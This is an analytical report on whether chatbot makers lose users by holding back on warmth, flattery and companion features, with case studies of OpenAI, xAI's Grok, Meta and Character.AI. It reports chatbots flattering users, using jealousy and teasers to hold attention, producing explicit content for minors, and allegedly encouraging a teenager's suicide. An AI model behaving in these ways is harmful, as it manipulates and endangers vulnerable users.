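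The GPT-5 launch was a poor test of tone because so much else changed. GPT-5 replaced ChatGPT's list of models with a single system, in which a router decided how much reasoning each question needed (Fortune, 2025). The router broke for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Paying users also complained about usage limits. People who cancelled that week may have done so because they missed GPT-4o's affection or because they were getting bad answers.

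OpenAI also reversed course too early to learn how many subscribers it would have lost by keeping the change. After one day, it could count cancellations but couldn't know how many angry subscribers would calm down or come back. On the other hand, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. Most people use ChatGPT for free, so they had to use the less warm model or leave.

### How many people protested and how many left

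*6K Reddit Users Trashed GPT-5, Altman Still Showed Up* (Maclang) reports that a thread criticizing GPT-5 drew more than 6,000 users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time (Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*), so the thread drew fewer than one in 100,000 of them. The number who left ChatGPT could have been much larger or smaller, since most people who stop using a product don't announce it on Reddit. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (TechRepublic) reports that some commenters said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but OpenAI hasn't published a count.

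Reddit users didn't all want more warmth, either. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum, from July to December 2025, and searched them for words associated with sycophancy. By a rough count of keywords, about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about it, and one person with health anxiety complained that even GPT-5 agreed with everything. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation, so a company that judged demand by the most prominent thread could reach different conclusions from week to week.

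OpenAI's user counts are more informative, but they don't isolate the effect of warmth. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in late April 2025 to 700 million in early August, or about 10% a month. The last official count before GPT-4o's retirement was 800 million, in January 2026, according to The Decoder. That is growth of less than 3% a month since August. The counts are rounded and may have been out of date, but growth clearly slowed after GPT-5 came out.

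This slowdown may be evidence that restraint loses users, but competition from Google may also explain it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, seems to have partly blamed the new model. In October he told staff that it wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Google had released a popular image generator a few weeks after GPT-5, and its Gemini app briefly overtook ChatGPT in the app store. In November its Gemini 3 model passed OpenAI's on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies.

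ChatGPT also missed OpenAI's goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The article adds that keeping subscribers remains a challenge. Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) mentions losses to Google among consumers and to Anthropic in coding and business. Neither article attributes these problems to a lack of warmth in ChatGPT.

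### Later changes and the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI then adjusted ChatGPT's tone in both directions. The table shows some of the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2025 | New guidelines discourage language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance | Cooler |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2's default personality becomes more conversational | Warmer |
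| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2's replies become more measured | Cooler |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 uses fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" | Less pressure to keep talking |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 becomes more natural in everyday conversation | Probably warmer |

The teasers resemble the hints that kept people in the conversation longest in De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye experiment. OpenAI cut back on them without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The release notes don't show how the change affected use.

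OpenAI also let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, or choose a style such as "Friendly". This lowers the commercial risk of a restrained default, because someone who finds it cold can change a setting instead of switching to a rival. It also makes the default less protective, since the people most attached to an affectionate chatbot are probably the most likely to turn the warmth up.

With these controls in place, OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), but this time OpenAI kept to its decision. Some business and education customers had access until April 3, when the model was removed from the last ChatGPT plans.

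The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand. Among 800 million users, it represents about 800,000 people. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so if one user in twelve paid, as in December 2026, about 1.2% of those who could choose it did so each day. OpenAI had also already made its newer models warmer in response to complaints, so many people who liked GPT-4o's warmth may have found enough of it in those models.

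Still, OpenAI could have absorbed the loss even if all of them had left. Altman told staff around this time that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, and at that rate it gains 800,000 users in less than a day. New free users don't replace the income from paying ones, but losing about 1% of subscribers wouldn't threaten a company of OpenAI's size.

### What OpenAI measures

Three days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

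A company that counts return visits has less reason to drag out conversations than one that counts hours. But flattery can also bring people back, as the test of HH suggested, so a company could keep its promise about time spent and still make its model more sycophantic.

Reporting on OpenAI's internal goals fits this reading. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure by April 2025, and Turley's message in October linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In December, after Google's gains, Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

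This evidence comes from employees and internal messages, not court documents, and neither newspaper reports a target for time spent. So OpenAI may well have kept its promise as written. A target for daily users would still make it hard to keep holding back on warmth, because any team that made the model less warm could see its daily user count fall.

### Adult content and advertising

OpenAI went further toward companionship in October 2025, when Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that some employees doubted that erotica fit OpenAI's mission, while investors worried that the revenue wouldn't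 justify the harm to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects first. In September, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and the feature had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI has held back on erotica while xAI, a direct competitor, sells sexually explicit role-play. ChatGPT never had the feature, so OpenAI hasn't had to take it away from anyone, and we can't tell how many users it would have attracted. The investors' objections suggest that leaving out erotica can be more profitable for a general assistant with a mainstream reputation.

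OpenAI has also held back more for teenagers than for adults. In August 2026 it launched a version for users aged 13 to 17 that is not allowed to suggest it has feelings for them. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this as an admission that OpenAI knows how to remove harmful features and leaves them in for adults because they are profitable. The launch shows that OpenAI can switch off this kind of warmth for some users, but it doesn't show that adults still get it because of profit. Adults may reasonably want more freedom than a company should give a 14-year-old.

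By contrast, OpenAI has expanded its advertising. It began showing ads in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

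In August, OpenAI's advertising revenue came to less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. That is probably too little to justify redesigning the model to keep people talking. But before February, OpenAI earned no advertising money from an extra hour of chat on a free account. If ad sales keep growing, it will forgo more revenue by keeping its promise not to try to increase the time people spend on ChatGPT.

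### OpenAI's room to hold back

OpenAI probably could have held back on warmth more than it did. Most of its users went without GPT-4o from August 2025, and ChatGPT kept growing, though more slowly. When OpenAI removed the model for good six months later, growth was picking up again. ChatGPT might have grown faster with a warmer model, but its continued growth makes it unlikely that making a chatbot moderately less warm would drive away a large share of a market leader's users. A smaller developer can't assume the same, since fewer people use its chatbot out of habit.

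OpenAI could give a much better answer from data it already has. It tests many changes to its models separately before combining them, so it may be able to show what the thumbs-up signal alone did to return visits in April 2025. It would need to publish the number of people, the duration and the effect size, with margins of error, for both that test and the test of HH.

It could also compare cancellations after the launch of GPT-5 between subscribers who had mostly used GPT-4o and those who had mostly used o3, the model it built for more technical work. Both groups lost their usual model and had to put up with the broken router, but the first group lost more warmth. With c for the share who cancel in a month, the estimated effect of losing GPT-4o's manner is

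(c after − c before among GPT-4o users) − (c after − c before among o3 users).

If cancellations rose from 5% to 8% among GPT-4o users and from 5% to 7% among o3 users, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or one percentage point. The two groups differ in other ways, and GPT-4o came back after a day, so this would probably understate how many subscribers OpenAI would have lost by not restoring it. GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 was not reversed in this way, so it allows a better comparison. OpenAI could report how many of the last daily GPT-4o users were still subscribing three months later, compared with subscribers who had used ChatGPT just as much but had already moved to GPT-5.2. If the two groups renewed at nearly the same rate, OpenAI could have waited out the August 2025 protest instead of giving in to it.

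## Whether companion personas won users for xAI and Meta

OpenAI made ChatGPT less warm and kept growing. But if restraint loses users, vendors that pushed companionship should have gained some. xAI and Meta are useful cases because each added personas to a general assistant that competes with ChatGPT. xAI's Grok also rose from almost nothing to third place among American chatbot apps in a year, and its companions launched midway through that year.

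### Grok's companions

xAI announced its first two companions on July 14, 2025. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) describes Ani, an anime-style woman for users to romance, and Rudi, a rude red panda. Conger, in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, adds Valentine, a flirtatious man with a vaguely British accent.

Accounts differ on who could use Grok's companions. *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend* (Engadget and Desmarais, 2025) reports that they were for paying subscribers. The Independent's *Musk’s AI launches two animated ‘companions’* says they were open to every Grok user who switched them on. By January 2026, subscribers had more access to the companions than free users did, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

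The companions work partly like a game. Conger reports that users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. Higher levels unlock racier content, such as Ani in lingerie. Common Sense Media's testers also found "streaks" that unlock clothing for a companion, and push notifications inviting users to continue a conversation, including sexual scenes.

xAI's written instructions for the characters were openly about holding attention. According to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, they told Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion had orders to bring up a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. This resembles what Ichihashi and Kim call addictiveness, because jealousy makes a companion worse to have but harder to put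 down. It can also backfire. One married man, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day, told Conger that it swore at him when he asked to end the intimate talk. He deleted his chat history.

Age checks were weak. The app asked for a birth year, and the website didn't ask for any age information. Knox and colleagues note that the iPhone app was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up when the companions launched. Users who gave an age under 18 got only "Good Rudi", a milder version of the panda, but in long conversations even it began replying in the adult companions' voices and with explicit content.

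Musk wanted the companions to increase use of Grok. Siddiqui and colleagues report that he championed a new measure at xAI, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. He was apparently disappointed by February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the companions had brought less engagement than xAI expected.

xAI didn't retreat from adult content, though. Common Sense Media's testers could still use the explicit companions in January 2026, and in June two recent xAI employees included adult role-play chats when they estimated how much of Grok's traffic was adult content. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Its draft filing for a stock market listing warned that Grok's adult mode could damage its reputation, according to Digital Today.

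### Two versions of Grok's market share

The research firm Apptopia estimates how many people use each chatbot's mobile app on a given day. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) used its data to report that Grok's share of daily American users rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026. A Reuters article, carried by The Financial Express as *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026), also used Apptopia's data but reported a rise from 1.9% to 17.8%.

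The two reports seem to differ only in which apps they count. Reuters' shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, so they exclude all other apps. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), Apptopia's own monthly brief, counts more apps, and those three have a combined share of 85.7%. Dividing each of the three apps' shares in the brief by 85.7% gives Reuters' figures almost exactly.

| App | Share of the larger group, January 2026 | Share divided by 85.7% | Share reported by Reuters |
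|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 17.7% | 17.8% |

The same calculation turns Grok's 1.6% in January 2025 into 1.9%. The lower series is better because Grok also competes with Claude, Copilot and others.

Both series cover only mobile apps, so they leave out people who use Grok inside X, Musk's social network, or any chatbot on a website. These could be most users. Blacker (2026), in *GenAI Chatbots*, gives Meta AI 2 million daily American users and an 18% share in July 2026, which implies about 11 million for all the apps together. Yet surveys suggest that a quarter of American adults, or more than 60 million people, use chatbots almost daily. Apptopia's estimates may also be too low.

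Grok looks smaller in surveys than in app data. In February 2026, 8% of American adults said they ever used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). That is about one Grok user for every five or six ChatGPT users, compared with one for every three in Apptopia's app data. Both measures can be right if people who choose Grok's app tend to open it often.

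Comparisons between Apptopia's briefs also need care. The January 2026 brief put ChatGPT at about 35% of daily American users and the next put it at 45.3%, although Apptopia describes ChatGPT's share as falling throughout this period. The firm must have changed which apps it counted or its method in between.

### When Grok gained its share

The timing of Grok's rise doesn't match the launch of its companions very well.

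| Month | Grok's share of daily American app users | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.6% | Grok's iPhone app comes out |
| August 2025 | About 12% | First full month with companions |
| December 2025 | 12.0% | |
| January 2026 | 15.2% | Scandal over sexualized images |
| May 2026 | 10.6% | Apptopia now counts Meta AI too |
| June 2026 | 8.7% | |

About three quarters of the increase up to January 2026 had happened by August 2025. Some of that early increase may have come in the few weeks after the companions launched, but the figures don't show how much. xAI had also released a new model, Grok 4, five days before the companions, so even weekly figures might not separate their effects.

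Grok's share was about 12% in both August and December. It should have kept rising in the autumn if the companions had still been drawing people in. The market was growing quickly, so Grok must still have been adding users, but the other apps together grew just as fast.

From August 2025 to February 2026, ChatGPT's share of daily American users fell from 57% to 42%, according to Apptopia's March 2026 brief, *Gen AI Chatbots*. Gemini, which has no companion persona like Grok's Ani, gained about 12 percentage points. Grok gained about three, nearly all in January.

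A chatbot app can also lose market share while gaining users. Blacker's February brief reports that the chatbot-app market grew by 152% in the year to January 2026. If that applies to daily American users, ChatGPT had about 65% more of them than a year earlier (2.52 × 45.3 / 69.1 = 1.65), and Grok had about 24 times as many. Much of Grok's growth could therefore have come from people new to chatbot apps. ChatGPT did lose daily American users in each of the four months to February, but by then most of the share it lost was going to Gemini.

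### Other explanations for Grok's rise

Grok is built into X, which had 550 million monthly users in March 2026. X puts Grok in its navigation bar and includes premium access to it with some paid subscriptions. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that he suspected this cross-promotion was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. Regional differences support his view. In February, Grok's share was over 15% in the United States but only 6% worldwide, and Apptopia attributes the gap to where X's users live. However, X was already promoting Grok before 2025, so distribution alone doesn't explain the timing of the growth.

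The increase in January 2026 has a more obvious cause. Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since at least the middle of 2025, but this became a trend in December, when xAI built its image-editing tools into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. Grok's daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, Kantrowitz reports. Sensor Tower separately estimated that average daily downloads were up 72% from the same period in December, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

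Grok gained 3.2 points of share that month, almost a quarter of its gain for the year. Some people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity after seeing the news. Others presumably wanted the images, which have little to do with companionship. An xAI executive said in February that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times as many as Google's image generator.

New models also bring in users. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and promoted it for interactive work and long-running agents. American downloads rose by 16.6% that month and daily users by 1.9%, according to Apptopia's September brief. Daily users had not increased since February, and the market as a whole shrank in August.

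Grok is free to try, and only 1.9 million of its 117 million monthly users, or about 1.6%, subscribed to a SuperGrok plan. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. The comparison somewhat undercounts Grok's paying users, because another 4.4 million people paid for X's premium plans, according to Social Media Today, and many of those plans include Grok. Still, xAI launched the companions mainly as a benefit for subscribers, and few of Grok's users have found them, or anything else in SuperGrok, worth paying for.

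### Evidence about the companions themselves

Neither xAI nor Apptopia has published how many people use Ani or the other companions. The Financial Times report is the most direct evidence, and it counts against the companions, though "less than expected" could still be a lot.

The best evidence that companion personas won users comes from The Information, quoted in Gruber (2026). Two recent employees estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar activity drove well over half of Grok's traffic. If they are right, xAI's looser rules have brought it much use that its stricter rivals turn away. But the estimate doesn't separate role-play from images and videos, and traffic overstates the number of people involved if a few of them generate images all day. According to Herald Business, even Grok's coding model received many requests for pornographic material, apparently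 because it was cheaper to use, so those users seem to have come for the price rather than for a relationship.

Grok's users became more engaged after the companions launched. Between August 2025 and February 2026, daily users' average time in the app rose from under 14 minutes to nearly 22. Grok's churn rate, the share of users who stop using the app within a month, fell by seven percentage points to about 36%. Attachment to Ani could have caused both changes, but so could image generation or better models. Claude's churn fell from 55% to 36% over the same months, even though Claude had no companions.

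Kantrowitz points out that 82% of Grok's weekly users are male, and that xAI built features such as Ani, an anime girlfriend, to attract men. However, men also make up 77.8% of Claude's users, so Grok's mostly male audience is weak evidence of Ani's appeal.

### Grok's decline in 2026

Many of the people who came to Grok at the start of 2026 soon left, whatever had attracted them. Its daily American users fell by 28.2% between April and June, according to Apptopia's July brief. Grok had 8.7% of daily users in June, but this isn't directly comparable with its earlier share of 15.2%, because Apptopia had started to count Meta AI, which had about 15% of daily users. Without Meta AI, Grok's share would have been about 8.7 / 0.85 = 10.2%. Grok lost about a third of its share in five months, assuming Apptopia made no other changes to the group.

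Grok's remaining users use it often. In June Apptopia classed 57% of them as high-frequency, the second-highest figure among the major chatbots and a share that had been growing as casual users left. Companions might explain this, since attached users have a reason to come back every day. But the frequent users seem to be losing interest too. In August the average time per user fell by 13.5%, and the heaviest tenth of users had cut back for three months in a row, though they still spent more time in the app than ChatGPT's or Claude's heaviest users.

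A vendor can grow as quickly as Grok did without offering companions. Claude's share of daily American users rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, a bigger gain in seven months than Grok had made in twelve, and Anthropic sells no companions or erotica. Apptopia credited Claude's early growth mainly to a better product and to advertising for the app, with some help from publicity over a dispute with the Pentagon. Claude's share slipped to 14.4% in August, so fast gains can fade for a vendor without companions too.

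### Meta's personas and its leaked guidelines

Meta started earlier than xAI and had a much larger audience. In September 2023 it introduced characters played by celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Paris Hilton, then dropped them within a year. In 2024 it opened AI Studio, where users create their own characters for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta also worked on having characters message people first. It said in 2025 that a character could follow up within 14 days if the user had started the conversation and sent at least five messages. Zuckerberg reportedly thought the team behind these products was too cautious.

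In August 2025 Reuters revealed the internal rules Meta had set for its chatbots. The 200-page document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", covered both the Meta AI assistant and the personas. It said it was acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* gives an example of permitted wording, in which a chatbot calls a child's body "a work of art". The rules also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

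Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist, according to Horwitz, who wrote the Reuters story. But according to the document, acceptable replies weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it set limits on what the chatbots could say and doesn't prove that Meta trained them to flirt with children.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children, and told Reuters they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", PC Gamer reports. Senator Markey's office objected that Meta had used the rules internally and changed them only because of the reporting.

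Later that August, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. It also limited which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters until it had a new version ready, though they could keep using the Meta AI assistant.

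It is hard to say how much competition drove this. Meta plainly tolerated a lot to make its chatbots engaging, but it backed down under public pressure without waiting for xAI or Character.AI to do the same. It could probably afford to, since teenagers' chats with AI characters earn very little compared with its advertising on Instagram and Facebook.

### Meta AI's place in the market

Meta's personas haven't obviously won users for its assistant. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 14% of American adults said they had ever used Meta AI, a smaller share than for ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, even though Meta had shown its assistant to nearly everyone with a WhatsApp or Instagram account.

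Meta AI's separate app has done better since then. Apptopia estimates that its share of daily American users rose from 15% in June 2026 to 18% in July and was 17.7% in August, narrowly ahead of Gemini's app and behind only ChatGPT's. But users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app in July, compared with about 22 minutes in ChatGPT, and Meta AI's churn rate reached 53% in August.

If personas made people attached to Meta AI, we would expect long sessions and low churn instead. However, most people meet Meta's characters inside Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp, and Apptopia's figures for the app don't count them there. The app could be gaining users for reasons unrelated to personas, while the characters could be doing well or badly elsewhere. Meta's total of a billion monthly users doesn't show the effect of personas either, because it counts someone who talks to a character every night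 the same as someone who once asked for a recipe in WhatsApp.

### What the two cases support

xAI's record supports a narrower claim than the one about companionship. A chatbot with loose rules on sexual content and a social network behind it can gain many users quickly, though Grok then lost a large share of them within months. The companions may have contributed to the growth before August 2025 and may help to keep the most devoted users. There is little sign that they took many people from ChatGPT, and the rivals that refused to copy them did at least as well. Meta's record is weaker evidence in either direction, because nobody outside the company can separate its personas from everything else it offers.

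This is somewhat encouraging for a developer that wants to leave out romantic companions, but less relevant to one that wants to cut flattery or ordinary warmth. Ani appeals to a minority and puts off some of the rest, whereas the experiments described earlier suggest that about half of users may prefer a chatbot that takes their side.

### Data that would settle the matter

xAI could compare how many companion users are still active after six months with how many similar non-users are. "Similar" would have to mean at least the same age, sex, country, subscription and amount of use before they first tried a companion. Even then the comparison would probably flatter the companions, because people who seek out Ani may have been more likely to stay anyway. It should also leave out people who mainly generate images.

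A randomized test would avoid most of this problem. xAI could show a prompt about the companions to a random half of its new adult users. Suppose that 20% of the prompted group try a companion, compared with 5% of the others, and that 41.5% of the prompted group are still active after six months, compared with 40%. The effect of the companions on the people whom the prompt persuaded is then

(41.5% − 40%) / (20% − 5%) = 10 percentage points.

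This assumes that the prompt affects retention only by getting people to try a companion. If it annoys some people who ignore it, the true effect is larger.

Meta may already have a natural experiment for measuring how much its AI characters increase use. When it removes them for teenagers, 17-year-olds will lose access and 18-year-olds will keep it, though the two groups otherwise use Meta's apps in much the same way. If, for example, time spent with Meta AI and its characters falls by 6% among 17-year-olds and by 2% among 18-year-olds, the characters accounted for roughly 4% of the younger group's use. Teenagers who lie about their age would make this estimate less accurate, and adults might react differently to losing the characters.

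Retention alone wouldn't show whether the users came from a rival. That would require tracking the same people across several apps. Apptopia did this in its July brief for people who downloaded a second chatbot, comparing the 30 days before with the 30 days after. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. In the other three combinations Apptopia tested, including Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in their original app. Apptopia didn't publish the result for ChatGPT users who downloaded Grok. If their time in ChatGPT fell, and fell most among those who took up a companion, that would be good evidence that companionship takes users from vendors that hold back on it.

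## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and its bankruptcy

xAI and Meta added personas to businesses that could survive without them, but Character.AI sold little else. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 chat freely with its characters, and less than a year later it filed for bankruptcy. A developer that is thinking of holding back could take this as a warning. But Character.AI had struggled to make money from the start, and families were already suing it over what its chatbots had said to children.

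### The lawsuits and the ban

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself minutes after talking to one of its chatbots. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families sued too. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a Texas case in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they kept children safe.

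On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first and gradually lower the limit. Afterward, they could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company also introduced a system for checking users' ages. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive at the time, expected some teenagers to leave but couldn't say how many.

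The company described its steps as "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It also said that questions from regulators had helped prompt them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step". She objected that it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent.

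Character.AI settled Garcia's suit and several others in early 2026. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that insurers reimbursed the company for "certain legal settlements". Neither the ban nor the settlements ended its legal troubles. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders in January, and in May Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that had posed as a licensed doctor.

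### How many users left

Public counts of Character.AI's users measure different things, so they don't show how many people left because of the ban. The table draws on court papers described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) and in two articles by Rijo (2026), *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* and *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*.

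| Count | What it covers | Who gave it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | Monthly users at some point before the ban | Often quoted, but hard to trace |
| 21.6 million | American accounts created by March 13, 2025, including 2.1 million with a declared age under 18 | Kentucky's attorney general, from company records |
| More than 20 million | Monthly users | State attorneys general, October 14, 2026 |
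| About 12 million | Monthly users worldwide | The chief executive, under oath, October 13, 2026 |
| About 163 million | Current and past users | The company's lawyers, October 13, 2026 |

The figure of more than 20 million was already circulating in May 2026, so the attorneys general may have been repeating an old number. The chief executive's figure of 12 million is probably the most reliable because he swore to it, but Rijo notes that he didn't make clear whether it dated from before or after the ban.

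If the number of users really did fall by 40%, from 20 million to 12 million, minors who gave their true age can't account for most of the drop. They held about 10% of American accounts, so if all of them had left and everyone else had stayed, Character.AI would still have had about 18 million users. Some of the others who left may have been minors registered as adults. The attorneys general think there were many such minors, because the company didn't check ages adequately from 2022 through 2025.

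Adults also had reasons to leave. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt on Reddit in 2026 over more ads, tighter limits on free use, new content filters and intrusive age checks. Users were especially angry that the company had replaced models they liked with one called PipSqueak 2. Several forums appeared for people who wanted to find an alternative or fight the changes. Even a reliably measured drop in users after November 2025 would therefore reflect much more than the ban.

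Nobody seems to have published a count of teenagers who moved to other apps or got around the age checks. The attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that minors could get around the ban, and that it didn't cover a feature called Stories, but Bot Mutiny reports no estimate of how many minors got around it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some posters described grief or distress when a platform changed or went down. That suggests some teenagers would have looked for a replacement, but people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users.

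### What Character.AI earned and spent

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. The next day Colin Adams, the new chief executive, gave the court a sworn statement about the company's finances. The cost figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes them from 404 Media's report on that statement. The revenue figures come from Rijo.

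| Period | Spending on computing power per month | Known revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
| 2025 | $10 million | $0.5 million from ads in July, their first full month |
| January to August 2026 | About $7 million | $5.3 million in August: $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads |

The company cut its computing costs by moving to cheaper chips and by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026, which it called an improvement. Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

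Character.AI also had its best month for revenue in August 2026, nine months after the ban. Adams credited the growth in subscriptions partly to more marketing, and the company had only recently started selling ads, so revenue might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting. But if the ban had wrecked the business, we would expect to see some sign of it in these figures.

Legal bills don't account for all of the losses either. Pay and benefits averaged about $2.5 million a month from January to August. Adding computing power brings the total to about $9.5 million a month, which is $4.2 million more than the company earned in its best month. Character.AI would therefore probably have lost money in August even without legal bills or any other expenses, though this estimate is rough because August's costs may have been below the eight-month average.

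With 12 million monthly users, the company earned about 44 cents per user in August and spent about 58 cents per user a month on computing power. Adams put average use at about 120 minutes a day. Few vendors could hope for more engagement than that, but the company's revenue still didn't cover its computing costs.

On these averages, Character.AI saved about 14 cents a month for each user who left. Teenagers were probably less likely to subscribe than the average user, which would make the saving larger, but some computing costs, such as training, don't fall when users leave. The ban could have saved or cost the company a little money, but it is hard to see how it could have cost millions of dollars a month.

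### The search for a buyer

Character.AI was already looking for a buyer or new funding before it announced the ban. It hired an investment bank for the search in August 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. The bank approached about 28 parties. They found the product and its engaged users impressive, but said that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. Only one made a proposal, which the company didn't consider workable.

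Disney eventually agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's technology, but didn't want the app, its users' data or their conversations. It wanted the staff much more, and expected to spend about $180 million over three years on pay and retention for roughly 65 employees, Rijo (2026) reports in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*. By the time of the filing, 66 of the 86 people who had worked at Character.AI in late September had accepted jobs at Disney.

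When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it still had $59.4 million in the bank, enough to cover about seven months of losses. It filed because it saw no way to replace that money. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would shut down the app if nobody bought it.

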